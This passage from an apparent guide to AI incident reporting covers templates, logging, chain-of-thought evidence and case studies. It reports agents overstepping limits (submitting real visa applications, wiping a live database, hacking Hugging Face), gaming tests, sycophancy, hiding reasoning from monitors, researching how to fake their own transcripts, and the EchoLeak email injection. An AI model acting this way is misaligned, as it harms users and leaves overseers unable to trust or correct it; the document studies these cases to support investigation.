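The form for initial and follow-up reports also has no field for corrective action. The closest field is the end date, which could show that the chatbot was working normally again by Thursday but not what the retailer had changed.

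### The templates side by side

| | OECD | CSET | EU, high-risk systems | EU, general-purpose models | Sidhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timeline | First known date (optional) | Start and end dates | Start, end and detection dates, and when the company knew it had to report | Start and end dates, or best approximations | Start, detection and end dates |
| System identity | Name, version and organisations (optional) | System card, model card, datasheet, organisations | EU database number, name, software version, serial and batch numbers | The model involved | Model name, version and intended use |
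| Behaviour | Part of a general description; steps to reproduce (optional) | No separate component | Part of one text box with effects and likely cause | Outputs, in the later root cause analysis | Separate field for observable behaviour |
| Causes | Six kinds of link; optional checkboxes for data, model and interactions | Technical and other factors | Likely cause first, root causes in the final report | Chain of events first, root cause analysis later | Suspected factors, in text and checkboxes |
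| Harm | Severity and type; numbers optional | Type and seven severity factors | Type; estimated number of users | Harm and people affected | Type, who and how; numbers optional |
| Corrective action | Own field (optional) | Own component | Two fields | Own field, including plans | No field in the initial and follow-up form |

Four of the five templates have a separate place for corrective action, but none has a field for evidence that the action worked. The retailer could write "instruction deleted" in any of the four without then testing the chatbot with questions about returns.

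### Why the templates differ

Sidhu and colleagues trace much of the variation to a lack of agreement on what incident reports are for. A report can alert an authority to a case that needs investigation, explain why the incident happened, or supply data for statistics. Information that serves one purpose well may be of little use for another.

An alert has to be quick. It needs to identify the system, describe the harm, indicate whether the danger continues and name someone the authority can call. A detailed account of the training data would delay it. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists early warning of harmful patterns as the first aim of reporting on high-risk systems, which helps explain why the form for these systems leaves root causes to the end.

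Explaining an incident's cause takes far more detail, but none of the five templates has a field specifically for the system prompt. The Commission's template for general-purpose models comes closest to covering what an investigator needs, because its root cause analysis includes inputs, outputs and failed safeguards. To supplement report forms, Dixon and Frase want an independent agency, like the US National Transportation Safety Board, to investigate significant incidents and find what reporters could not know.

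Statistics depend on many people answering the same question in the same way. The OECD's criteria suit this purpose best, with standard lists for the industry, the business function and how widely the system is in use. But making the date and the model version optional weakens them. If a hundred shops reported wrong answers that began on the same Monday, after the same model update, an analyst could find the pattern only if the shops had filled in both fields.

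A single long form could serve all three purposes, but people would be less willing to complete it. A reasonable length also depends on how many reports are expected. The EU AI Act limits mandatory reporting to serious incidents, whereas Dixon and Frase would include all incidents and near misses. Sidhu and colleagues point out that wider reporting could reveal harms that look minor individually, but would create more work for reporters and authorities, especially if staff must read every report. A long form is reasonable for reporting ten deaths a year, but much less so for reporting every bad answer about returns.

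### Reporting in stages

Staged reporting partly resolves this conflict. The company sends a short initial report while the facts are uncertain, adds follow-up reports as it learns more, and closes the case with a final report. The AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems begin with an incomplete report, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*.

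The European Commission built the reporting stages into its form for high-risk AI systems. The company marks each report as initial, follow-up, final, or combined initial and final. In the earlier reports, it gives its preliminary findings, the investigations it still plans and the date of the next report. If the event turns out not to be a serious incident, the company can close the case as non-reportable but must explain why. This option makes it easier to report early, because the company can openly correct a false alarm.

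For general-purpose models, the initial report is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Updates follow every four weeks until the developer resolves the incident, and the final report is due within 60 days after that. This template has no field for the report's status, although act legal remarks that one would expect it to. An official with two reports on the same incident might therefore have to work out from the contents which one is current. The OECD's 29 criteria have no field for the stage either.

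The chatbot case shows what a first report can realistically contain. Suppose the retailer learns of the problem at the end of the third week, when a customer who has just lost a refund sends a screenshot. Staff find the stored conversation, read the system prompt and delete the leftover line that afternoon.

| Field | Day one | After an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Detection date | Known | Same date |
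| Start date | Unknown | The Monday of the model update |
| Behaviour | One wrong answer, word for word | 300 wrong answers and the questions before them |
| System identity | Product name, perhaps the current version | Versions before and after the update, from the AI company |
| Causes | Suspected: the leftover line | The line in combination with the new version |
| Harm | One lost refund; total unknown | Forty lost refunds and their total value |
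| Corrective action | Line deleted | Repayments, further changes and test results |

Some of the missing facts are already in the retailer's files. Searching the stored conversations would turn up the 300 wrong answers within days. The retailer would have to get the model versions from the AI company, which could take longer. The number of lost refunds can't be final on day one, because later returns may add to it.

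The cause is the entry most likely to mislead. On day one, the retailer would sensibly tick human error on the OECD form, since an employee forgot to remove the line. Once it learned about the model update, it would also tick the box linking the incident to the model. If it never sends a follow-up, the statistics will record only human error and leave out the AI company's part, even though the same problem may affect many of that company's other customers. Whoever runs the database should therefore keep first impressions separate from final findings and count the cases that never received a final report.

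An early repair can also remove evidence. Latham & Watkins notes that under the AI Act, a provider must inform the authorities before altering a high-risk system in ways that could affect later analysis of the causes. The rule would not apply to a retailer with an ordinary chatbot, but the retailer would still be wise to save a dated copy of the system prompt before deleting the line.

### Checkboxes and free text

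Perset and colleagues use yes/no questions and lists of options to make reports consistent and easy to compare. Lists also help reporters who don't know which details matter. A shop manager might not think to mention that the chatbot could pay refunds by itself, but could easily choose its level of autonomy from four descriptions.

But a list can contain only what its designers expected. On the OECD form, the retailer would choose customer service as the business function, chatbots as the task and economic loss as the harm. A shop whose chatbot invented a discount and one whose chatbot quoted last year's prices could tick the same boxes, and the difference would appear only in the description. Categories also become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues give the example of a list of AI methods written before the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. On such a list, most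 incidents would now fall under "other".

Free-text answers can capture things a form's designers didn't expect. Frase and Dixon illustrate this in *AI Incident Collection* with two US financial report forms, the messier of which is better at catching new problems. But Sidhu and colleagues warn that open questions with too little guidance may produce uninformative reports unless a formal investigation follows. "The chatbot gave incorrect information" would truthfully answer the Commission's question about what went wrong, but it would be almost useless.

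Most of the templates combine multiple-choice categories with written descriptions. Dixon and Frase suggest this for the type of harm, and Sidhu and colleagues for suspected causes. The best division between the two formats probably depends on who has to make the judgement. Dates, version numbers and counts of customers need little interpretation, so they belong in structured fields. Reporters should describe what the system did in plain words, preferably with the output copied in full. Causes are harder, because the person filling in the form is often guessing and may have a reason to prefer one box over another.

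It may be better for reporters to describe the causes they suspect and for trained analysts to assign categories later. Analysts could then re-sort old reports when a better list of categories is available, which they can't do if the only record of the cause is a ticked box for "human error". Sorting thousands of reports may take more time than a database's staff have. Language models could do much of the first sorting if staff check a sample and keep the original text.

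## Recording what the model did

A record should begin with facts an observer could have checked, so that analysts can assign causes later. These facts are the instructions the system received, the text it produced, the actions it took, and the order in which these events happened.

A strange output can have many causes. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, examined Microsoft's records and named faulty hardware, wrong settings, code defects and misuse as possible sources of unexpected output. A faulty graphics processor alone can make a model produce gibberish. If an engineer writes "training problem" on the first day, colleagues may spend a week checking the training data before anyone tests the processor.

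### Describing behaviour without explaining it

The visa applications that Anthropic's model submitted during testing make a good example. A poor description of them might read:

> The model got frustrated with a broken practice form, ignored its instructions and tried to trick the State Department into accepting fake visa applications.

A better one, based on the account by Hoefer, would be:

> The model's task was to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice copy did not load, the model opened the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026. The department processed none of them.

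Nobody observed frustration or an attempt to trick anyone. "Ignored its instructions" may also be wrong, since it is true only if someone had told the model to stay off the live site. The second version mentions the failed page before the live one without claiming that the first led to the second, so an investigator can still check whether the model ever went to the live site when the practice copy loaded normally. Quoting the task word for word would improve this version further.

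Less dramatic words such as "hallucinated", "misunderstood" and "forgot" cause the same problem, because they are also explanations. "The chatbot hallucinated a return policy" would be false in the retailer's case, because the 90-day figure was in the system prompt. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan sort agents' errors into failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action, but they stress that these labels don't imply a human-like mental state. The labels also belong to the later analysis of causes.

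Some laws require a judgement about deception. For example, one type of critical safety incident under California's SB 53, as Sidhu and colleagues quote it, involves a model that "uses deceptive techniques" against its developer. A reporter can record that judgement in a separate field and cite the observed behaviour as evidence. If the model wrote "I should hide this" in its chain of thought, the record should quote the sentence as model output, without treating it as proof of a plan.

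Sidhu and colleagues ask reporters to describe what the system "did or failed to do". A failure to act makes sense only if the reader knows what the system was expected to do, so "The agent did not request approval" is useful if the record also quotes the rule that required approval.

### The evidence, item by item

Suppose again that the retailer's refund agent, which may pay up to $100 without approval, pays an angry customer $2,000. An investigator would first want the exact version of the model and of the system around it. A product name is not enough, because the AI company can replace the model behind it, as it did with the chatbot. Investigators need the version to rerun the conversation on the right model and to work out which incidents involve the same system, including whether complaints from before and after an update belong together.

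The system prompt shows which limits the agent had received. If the $100 limit appeared only in the staff handbook, the agent had never received the rule it broke. Undated guidance from the Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to log the version of the system prompt so that they know which rules existed at the time. Without that record, a later edit to the prompt may erase the evidence.

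The customer's full, verbatim messages show whether the customer asked for $2,000 or pasted in text that the agent treated as an instruction. A summary such as "customer complained about a sofa" would not show either.

Sampling settings matter because a model generates text partly at random. The temperature controls how often the software picks a less likely continuation, and the seed is the number that starts its random choices. An investigator can rerun the conversation many times at the same temperature to estimate whether the agent pays $2,000 once in ten attempts or once in a thousand. Reusing the original seed makes the same output more likely. Without the original settings, the agent may behave differently in the reruns than it did in the incident, and the estimate may be wrong.

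The agent may also have read documents that the customer never saw, such as a policy page, an order history or an old email. The Isle of Man centre recommends logging which documents the system retrieved, through which connection, and whether the system allowed or blocked access. A file name may not be enough, because somebody can edit the file later. If the retailer keeps no copy of the page as the agent read it, an outdated policy could look like something the model made up.

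The record should include the model's outputs word for word. A paraphrase could turn "returns are often possible within 90 days" into "you can return it within 90 days", and customers might act differently on the two statements. The record should also show where each output went, since the same text can end up on a screen, in an email or in a database query.

Scaffolding can filter or shorten both the text a model receives and the text it produces, so the customer may not see what the model actually wrote. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because some of the terminal's error messages never reach it. They recommend separate logs for the model and for each component around it, including any second model that checks the first one's answers.

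Logs of tool calls show what the agent did. If an agent says "I have refunded $2,000", the payment tool's log shows whether any money moved. For each call, the Isle of Man centre wants the tool's name, the details the agent sent, the target system, whether a person approved the call, and the result. If the first payment returned an error and the agent tried again, the log might show two payments. Ezell and colleagues add the state of the tool before and after the call, and how the agent got access to it. Even good logs have gaps. For example, if an agent works in a browser and its log consists of screenshots, an investigator may not be able to tell whether the user or the agent accepted a data collection policy in an earlier session.

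Outsiders lacked most of this evidence for EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data without any action by the user. Microsoft fixed the flaw after researchers reported it. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. They would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs, the model's reasoning and the change log for Microsoft's defences to find out.

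Missing evidence also makes the response less precise. Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that responders who can't observe the basis for an AI system's decisions may misjudge the extent of an incident and suspend far more than necessary. The retailer might have to shut down the whole refund service because it couldn't tell which payments were affected.

### What a chain of thought can prove

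The chain of thought might show that the $100 limit came up just before the payment, or that it never came up. Ezell and colleagues cite an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought openly included a strategy for cheating by skipping the tests on its code.

Researchers have good evidence, however, that a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced its answer. In a typical experiment, they add a hint to a question, then check whether the answer follows the hint and whether the reasoning mentions it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that reasoning models disclose relying on a hint less than 20 per cent of the time. The retailer's leftover line worked much like a hint, and the chatbot's reasoning could easily have omitted it. An investigator who took that omission as proof that the line had no effect would have wrongly ruled out the system prompt as a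 cause.

Written reasoning can also mislead about when the model reached its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) compared when a model's internal state first indicated its answer with when its written reasoning reached that answer. Across nine models and seven sets of reasoning problems, the two often did not match, most commonly because the written reasoning continued after the model had settled on an answer. All nine were openly available models with 7 to 32 billion weights, so the result may not hold for the largest commercial models.

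However, *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a comparison in which three reasoning models were much more faithful than models not trained to reason, although the test used only one type of hint and one set of exam questions. A chain of thought is therefore probably better evidence when an agent took fifty steps to work out a break-in than when a model gave a one-sentence answer about returns.

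Training can make a model's chain of thought less useful as evidence. According to Ezell and colleagues, models that developers penalise for reasoning about cheating may learn to hide the behaviour. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) cites models that produced harmless-looking reasoning while doing something harmful, after training that monitored their reasoning. A record that relies on a chain of thought should state whether the developer trained the model in this way, and whether the text is the original or a summary.

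Investigators can sometimes test whether a particular passage in a model's reasoning affected what it did. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) treats a reasoning trace as weak evidence if researchers can change it without changing the answer. If the refund agent's reasoning includes the sentence "This customer is very upset, so a large refund is appropriate," an investigator could delete that sentence, let the model continue from there and repeat this a hundred times. If the agent still pays $2,000 almost every time, the customer's anger is a poor explanation for the refund. The retailer would probably need the AI company's help to run this test.

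### What goes in the report and what stays on file

Full logs can be enormous and may contain private or commercially sensitive material. Ezell and colleagues divide the evidence into what a report should include and what developers and deployers should keep for investigators who ask for it.

| | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Redacted logs, or the relevant parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and other components, with times, locations, and anonymised user and session numbers |
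| The system | Exact model and system version; links to public documentation; settings such as temperature and seed, if not sensitive | Technical and training documentation, test results, and a change log for every new version |
| Tools | Name, version, permitted actions, accessible data, instructions for use, login requirements | What the agent did or attempted, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, errors, and the tool's state before, during and after |

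For severe incidents, they also want developers to have a secure way to give investigators access to the scaffolding code or the model itself. Investigators could, for example, work on the developer's premises.

The system prompt falls under activity logs in this scheme, so a company could leave it out of the report as sensitive. The retailer's report would then omit the most useful evidence. Quoting the relevant line and withholding the rest would be better. A company that withholds something should at least state that it exists, so that investigators know to request it.

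### Keeping the logs and protecting them

Investigators can request logs only until they are deleted. When Ezell and colleagues wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it had detected a violation of its usage policies. If the retailer relied on copies kept for 30 days and discovered the wrong answers at the end of the third week, it would start losing the earliest conversations about ten days later. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store no data by default unless the law required it, which may make a full investigation impossible.

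Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period and extending that period if an investigation becomes necessary. They suggest longer periods from the start for agents that help with financial decisions, use people's accounts or see weapons-related content. The refund agent would qualify for a longer period, but a chatbot that only answers questions about sofas might not. Practice is still developing. NIST, NSA and CISA list collecting and retaining evidence as the fifth of their ten practices, but in November NIST still counted monitoring and evidence collection among its areas for future work.

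Logs also need protection against changes. Sidhu and colleagues want companies to store them in a form that makes unauthorised edits detectable, limit access by role and record who looks at them. One common method uses a hash, a short code computed from a text, which changes if anyone alters a single character. Each log entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so if someone edits an entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next one. Somebody who controls the whole log could recompute every hash, so the company should regularly store the latest hash somewhere else.

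Hashes cannot expose an entry that was false from the start, which matters if an agent can influence its own records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigation found that agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. The retailer's payment tool should keep its own log where the refund agent cannot reach it, so that investigators can compare that log with the agent's records.

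### Privacy

Customers tell chatbots their names and addresses, and sometimes private details such as why a sick relative needs a particular bed. Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that their principles conflict here, because collecting less personal data reduces the damage from a leak but can leave too little information in the logs to trace an incident.

If full prompts are too sensitive to store, the Isle of Man centre suggests keeping either redacted text or a hash with the time, the user and the model. With a hash, the retailer could confirm that a customer's copy of a message is genuine, but it could not read the message if nobody else had kept it. Redaction can remove too much, since software that masks every number to hide card details would also mask "90 days".

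A log can still identify people after their names are removed. Anyone with the delivery list could identify the buyer from a conversation about a green velvet sofa delivered to a small village on a certain Tuesday. Sidhu and colleagues cite research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymised data, and they recommend checking whether combining several logs could identify people. Companies should therefore still treat pseudonymous logs as personal data. The retailer could keep the full conversations for a limited time, tightly restrict access to them, and put only the relevant sentences in its report.

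### Putting events in order

Suppose the refund agent asks a delivery company's agent whether a sofa arrived damaged, receives a reply at 10:00 and pays at 10:02. If the delivery company's clock runs four minutes fast, its log shows the reply at 10:04. Anyone who merged the two logs by time would conclude that the refund agent paid without waiting for an answer.

The companies can avoid this by recording how far each clock was off and by giving every request a number that appears in both logs. A reply must come after its request, so the order remains clear even if the clocks are wrong. The Isle of Man centre recommends such shared identifiers for linking activity across systems. Inside a single company, an agent system may include several sub-agents, and the logs should show the sender and recipient of each task or message passed between them.

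The Hugging Face incident presented this problem on a much larger scale. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and 700 of them joined the attack. To establish whether an agent acted on another's message, an investigator needs to know both when the message was posted and when that agent read it.

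The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. After the first visit, they had questions about how OpenAI had put together the sets of transcripts. After the second, they noted that the transcripts were incomplete, and OpenAI then provided a more comprehensive set. A record based on logs should include how many transcripts exist, how many the investigators examined and who selected them.

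### Four dates, and who noticed

The visa applications date from May and August, but Anthropic disclosed them in October. If a form has only one "date of incident" field, someone could enter any of the three months, so the form needs separate fields for four dates.

The start is when the system first did what the record describes, though this can depend on which activity an investigator includes. OpenAI's Hugging Face investigation covered the period from 26 June to include earlier related activity, although the incident itself began with test runs on 7 July. Detection is when a person or a monitor first identified the problem. Notification usually needs several entries, because the retailer might tell the AI company on Friday, its customers the following week and an authority later still or never.

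The end date of an incident is the least clear. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's form for high-risk systems does not define "end date". The retailer would do best to give both the date it fixed the chatbot and the date of the last lost refund.

The record should state when the problem started, when it was detected, and who or what detected it. The best figures on detection come from a study by Chen and colleagues of incidents in Microsoft's internal database between June 2020 and February 2024. They selected hundreds of thousands of incidents that were linked to a generative AI service or had words such as "GPT" in the title, and compared them with an equal number from other cloud services. People, including engineers and customers, reported 38.3 per cent of the generative AI incidents, against 13.7 per cent of the others. Automated monitors caught the rest, but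 11.0 per cent of their alerts about generative AI were false alarms, compared with 3.8 per cent for the other services.

Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. Almost half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors were adapted from tools for other kinds of service. The figures come from one company. They end in early 2024, before agents were common, so the share may be different now.

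Most of these incidents were also not AI incidents in the sense of harm caused by a model's behaviour. Among the smaller set of severe cases the researchers classified by hand, about half involved poor performance, such as slow or failing services, and over a third involved failed deployments. Only 14.5 per cent involved invalid output, including low-quality answers and malfunctioning content filters. The 38.3 per cent therefore doesn't measure how often people are the first to notice a harmful answer. That share could well be higher, since Chen and colleagues note that users often notice and report invalid output.

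## Recording the training and deployment conditions that contributed

A complete log of the retailer's chatbot would show what it told 300 customers, but might not show that the leftover line and the new model version together caused the error. Each was a contributing factor, a condition that made the incident possible or more likely, whether or not it was the main cause. To record such factors, investigators need to know where to look and how to test what they suspect.

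### Where to look

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan sort the causes of agents' incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

System factors are the parts of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next. They include the training data, which may be false, unrepresentative or deliberately poisoned, and the feedback from people or other models, which may reward the wrong behaviour. They also include the learning methods that use data and feedback to change the model's weights. A poor method can make a model forget something useful or memorise something private. The system prompt and the scaffolding are system factors too.

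Contextual factors depend on the task and setting. The task may be vague, or two instructions may conflict. Tools may be missing, broken, insecure or more powerful than the job requires. Information may be inaccessible, out of date or planted by an attacker. For example, a support agent that normally looks up a customer's past orders might give generic advice whenever it reaches its lookup limit.

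Cognitive errors, the failures of observation, understanding, decision-making and action, come just before the harm, and system and contextual factors lead to them.

The table applies the framework to the refund agent that paid $2,000 despite its $100 limit. Each entry is a possible explanation for an investigator to check.

| Group | Factor | Possible explanation | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
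| System | Training and feedback data | Raters preferred agents that calmed angry customers | AI company |
| System | Learning methods | The model learned to respect limits only in situations like those in training | AI company |
| System | System prompt | The prompt states the limit vaguely or omits it | Retailer |
| System | Scaffolding | The code cuts long prompts short and drops the limit | Retailer |
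| Context | Task | "Settle the complaint" conflicts with the limit | Retailer |
| Context | Tools | The payment tool accepts any amount | Retailer |
| Context | Information | An old policy page gives a higher limit | Retailer |
| Cognitive | Observation | The agent misses the limit in a long conversation | Nobody directly |
| Cognitive | Understanding | It applies the limit to each item, not to the whole order | Nobody directly |
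| Cognitive | Decision | It puts the customer's demand above the retailer's rule | Nobody directly |
| Cognitive | Action | It leaves out a decimal point and pays $2,000 for $20.00 | Nobody directly |

If investigators stopped at identifying a cognitive error, they would not find anything that someone could change. Cognitive errors are more useful for finding patterns across incidents. For example, some models refuse a malicious request in plain text but comply when it is encoded, which Ezell and colleagues class as a failure of understanding. Developers could use a group of such cases to decide which kinds of input to test.

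A factor can fit more than one group. For example, the reward function used in training is part of the system, but it also encodes the goal of a task. Ezell and colleagues advise analysts to put such a factor in whichever group best helps them find a fix.

### What the framework took from aviation

The idea of a chain of causes comes from the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a method for investigating aviation accidents. Shappell and Wiegmann (2000), in *The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System*, noted that human error contributed to 70 to 80 per cent of civil and military aviation accidents. Yet most reporting systems were not based on any theory of human error, so it took a lot of work to determine from their records what might prevent the next accident.

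According to SKYbrary's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)* (2024), the US Navy was the first to use HFACS, which draws heavily on James Reason's "Swiss cheese" model. In that model, every layer of defence has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. HFACS has four levels. From closest to the accident to furthest away, they are unsafe acts (such as a pilot's slip), preconditions (such as bad weather), unsafe supervision (such as a manager planning an unsuitable flight) and organisational influences.

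Ezell and colleagues kept the chain but did not include separate categories for supervision or organisation. Those levels matter in the retailer's case, where nobody was responsible for removing seasonal lines from the system prompt and nobody tested the chatbot after the model changed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, uses the same three groups but also covers whether human oversight and escalation worked, and how the interface shaped users' understanding of what the agent could do. A form based on the framework should add a place for this information.

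### Inferring causes from public reports

People outside the company usually have to infer an incident's causes from news stories. *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) proposed a taxonomy called Goals, Methods and Failures for doing this in the AI Incident Database.

An annotator first labels what the system was for, such as translation, which the reports nearly always reveal. The annotator then uses earlier incidents with the same goal, along with technical knowledge, to infer how the system probably worked. Finally, the annotator infers the likely technical causes of the failure, such as "distributional bias", roughly meaning training data that misrepresent some groups or situations. Annotators link every label to a passage in the reports, explain their reasoning, and mark the label "known" if they are nearly certain or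 "potential" if they think it likely but are less sure.

In the first 41 incidents, 51 per cent of the labels for goals, methods and causes were only "potential". If every goal was "known", about 61 per cent of the method and cause labels were "potential". The annotators found an average of 3.78 technical failure causes per incident, so a form with room for one cause would have left out most of them.

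One weakness is that earlier guesses can influence later ones. If early annotators often blame biased data for chatbots' offensive remarks, later annotators will see that label whenever they look up a similar case. The "potential" marker helps only if people keep it when they count causes. Ezell and colleagues mention a chatbot whose offensive remarks about minorities received the label "distributional bias". They point out that an investigator with internal records might find a more precise cause, such as instructions to human raters that skewed the feedback.

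Developers have records of the training and deployment conditions that contribute to incidents. In three explanations published in 2025, they traced the fault to training, the system prompt and the infrastructure that runs the model.

### A training cause: GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. In a test that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

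OpenAI traced the change to reinforcement learning. In this stage of training, a model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring responses become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

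For example, suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer three points above a flattering one, and two new signals each score the flattering answer two points higher. Adding either new signal alone leaves the honest answer one point ahead, but adding both puts the flattering answer one point ahead, so testing the signals separately would not reveal the problem.

The published evidence for this explanation is thin. OpenAI described no experiment in which it retrained the model without the new signal, though the timing shows that the update caused the change in the model's behavior, and it is plausible that users reward agreement. OpenAI called the explanation an "early assessment" and wrote that the changes "may have played a part". Its first account, published on 29 April and reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), cited too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI first mentioned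 the weakened primary signal in its account of 2 May. A record should keep both versions with their dates, so that readers can see how the explanation developed.

OpenAI's standard pre-launch tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because of the positive results from users. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used, so a model that had learned to win approval would naturally do well in them.

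OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the harm, then spent about 24 hours from Monday rolling back to the earlier model. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let behavioural problems block a launch.

### A changed instruction: Grok

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In one example from Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, a user asked about a baseball player's salary and received a reply about attacks on white farmers.

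xAI's statement, which VentureBeat printed in full, blamed an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning. The change told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. This is a more direct explanation than OpenAI's, because a system prompt affects every conversation immediately. The behaviour also stopped within hours, and Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI reversed the change.

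xAI did not publish the altered wording, name the person responsible or explain how the change got through. Without the wording, nobody outside the company could test whether it would produce such replies. Grok told a user that a "rogue employee" had changed its prompts. An investigator should give that reply no weight, since a chatbot cannot observe who edits its prompt and may be repeating what people are posting.

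xAI said someone had circumvented its existing review of prompt changes. The company promised extra controls and a round-the-clock monitoring team, and began publishing Grok's system prompts. xAI had also attributed an incident in February to an unauthorised change, so this was at least the second such case (The Decoder, 2025). After Grok posted antisemitic messages in July, US lawmakers asked xAI which of the promised controls it had introduced (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025).

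xAI's explanation of the July incident was much better. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company as saying that an update had brought back old instructions, and that "multiple ablations and experiments" had identified the lines responsible. (An ablation removes one part of a system to see what changes.) xAI quoted three lines, including one telling Grok to match the tone and context of the post it was answering. Other researchers could put those lines into a prompt and try them.

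### A fault in serving the model: Claude

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained of worse answers. Some who wrote in English received replies containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some received code with obvious errors. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributed the problems to three bugs in the systems that run the models.

The earliest bug began on 5 August and sent some requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests at first. On 29 August a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across servers made it far more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 per cent. Later messages in a conversation tended to go to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing. In late August a wrong setting on servers using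 Google's TPU chips caused the stray characters.

Another change in late August exposed a fault in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for those chips. The software picks out the most probable candidates for the next piece of text before choosing one, but a fast, approximate method of finding them sometimes returned completely wrong candidates. A workaround for a related problem had accidentally hidden this fault since December 2024. Anthropic's engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause.

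The evidence for the compiler fault was strong. Engineers wrote a short program that triggered it on demand, and the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. Anthropic also reported different levels of certainty for different models. It confirmed the fault for Haiku 3.5, found user reports about Opus 3 that were consistent with it, and could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4, where it reversed the change as a precaution. Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on its public status page, *Model output quality* (2025), on 12 September, while it was still investigating.

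Anthropic's usual tests missed the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three bugs overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause.

Anthropic corrected the routing, reversed the faulty changes and replaced the approximate method with an exact one. It added a check for unexpected characters and planned to test quality continuously on the systems that customers use.

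None of the four kinds of system factor in Ezell and colleagues' framework clearly covers a compiler or a misconfigured chip, although they say their list is incomplete and forms should allow for new factors. A record with only the model's name and version would also have missed these causes, since two customers using the same version could have had very different results. The record would need to include the hardware platform and server configuration as well.

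### Testing a suspected cause

The basic test is to run the same inputs with and without the suspected factor. Suppose the retailer and the AI company ask the chatbot the same 1,000 questions about returns under each combination of model version and system prompt, and count how often it gives the 90-day figure.

| | Leftover line in the prompt | Line removed |
|---|---|---|
| Old model version | 0 | 0 |
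| New model version | 20 | 0 |

All four results together show that the error required both the new model and the line in the prompt. Someone who only compared the two versions using the existing prompt would blame the new model, while someone who only deleted the line from the current chatbot would blame the line. Every test must use the same questions, since a change in what customers ask could otherwise explain the difference, and there must be enough questions to catch a mistake that appears in one conversation in fifty.

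Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, turned this kind of test into a general method. They treat an incident report as a claim that an agent causes a certain harm, *h*, more often when a certain hazard, *H*, is present. For a model *M*, the size of the effect is:

τ(M) = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(not H)]

Here "do" means that the experimenters add or remove the hazard themselves, so nothing else should differ between the two situations. In one of their cases, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database in July 2025, reportedly because its development work shared a database with the live site. The researchers built one copy of the setup with a shared database and another in which the software tests used a temporary database. Current models wiped the data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 sessions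 without it.

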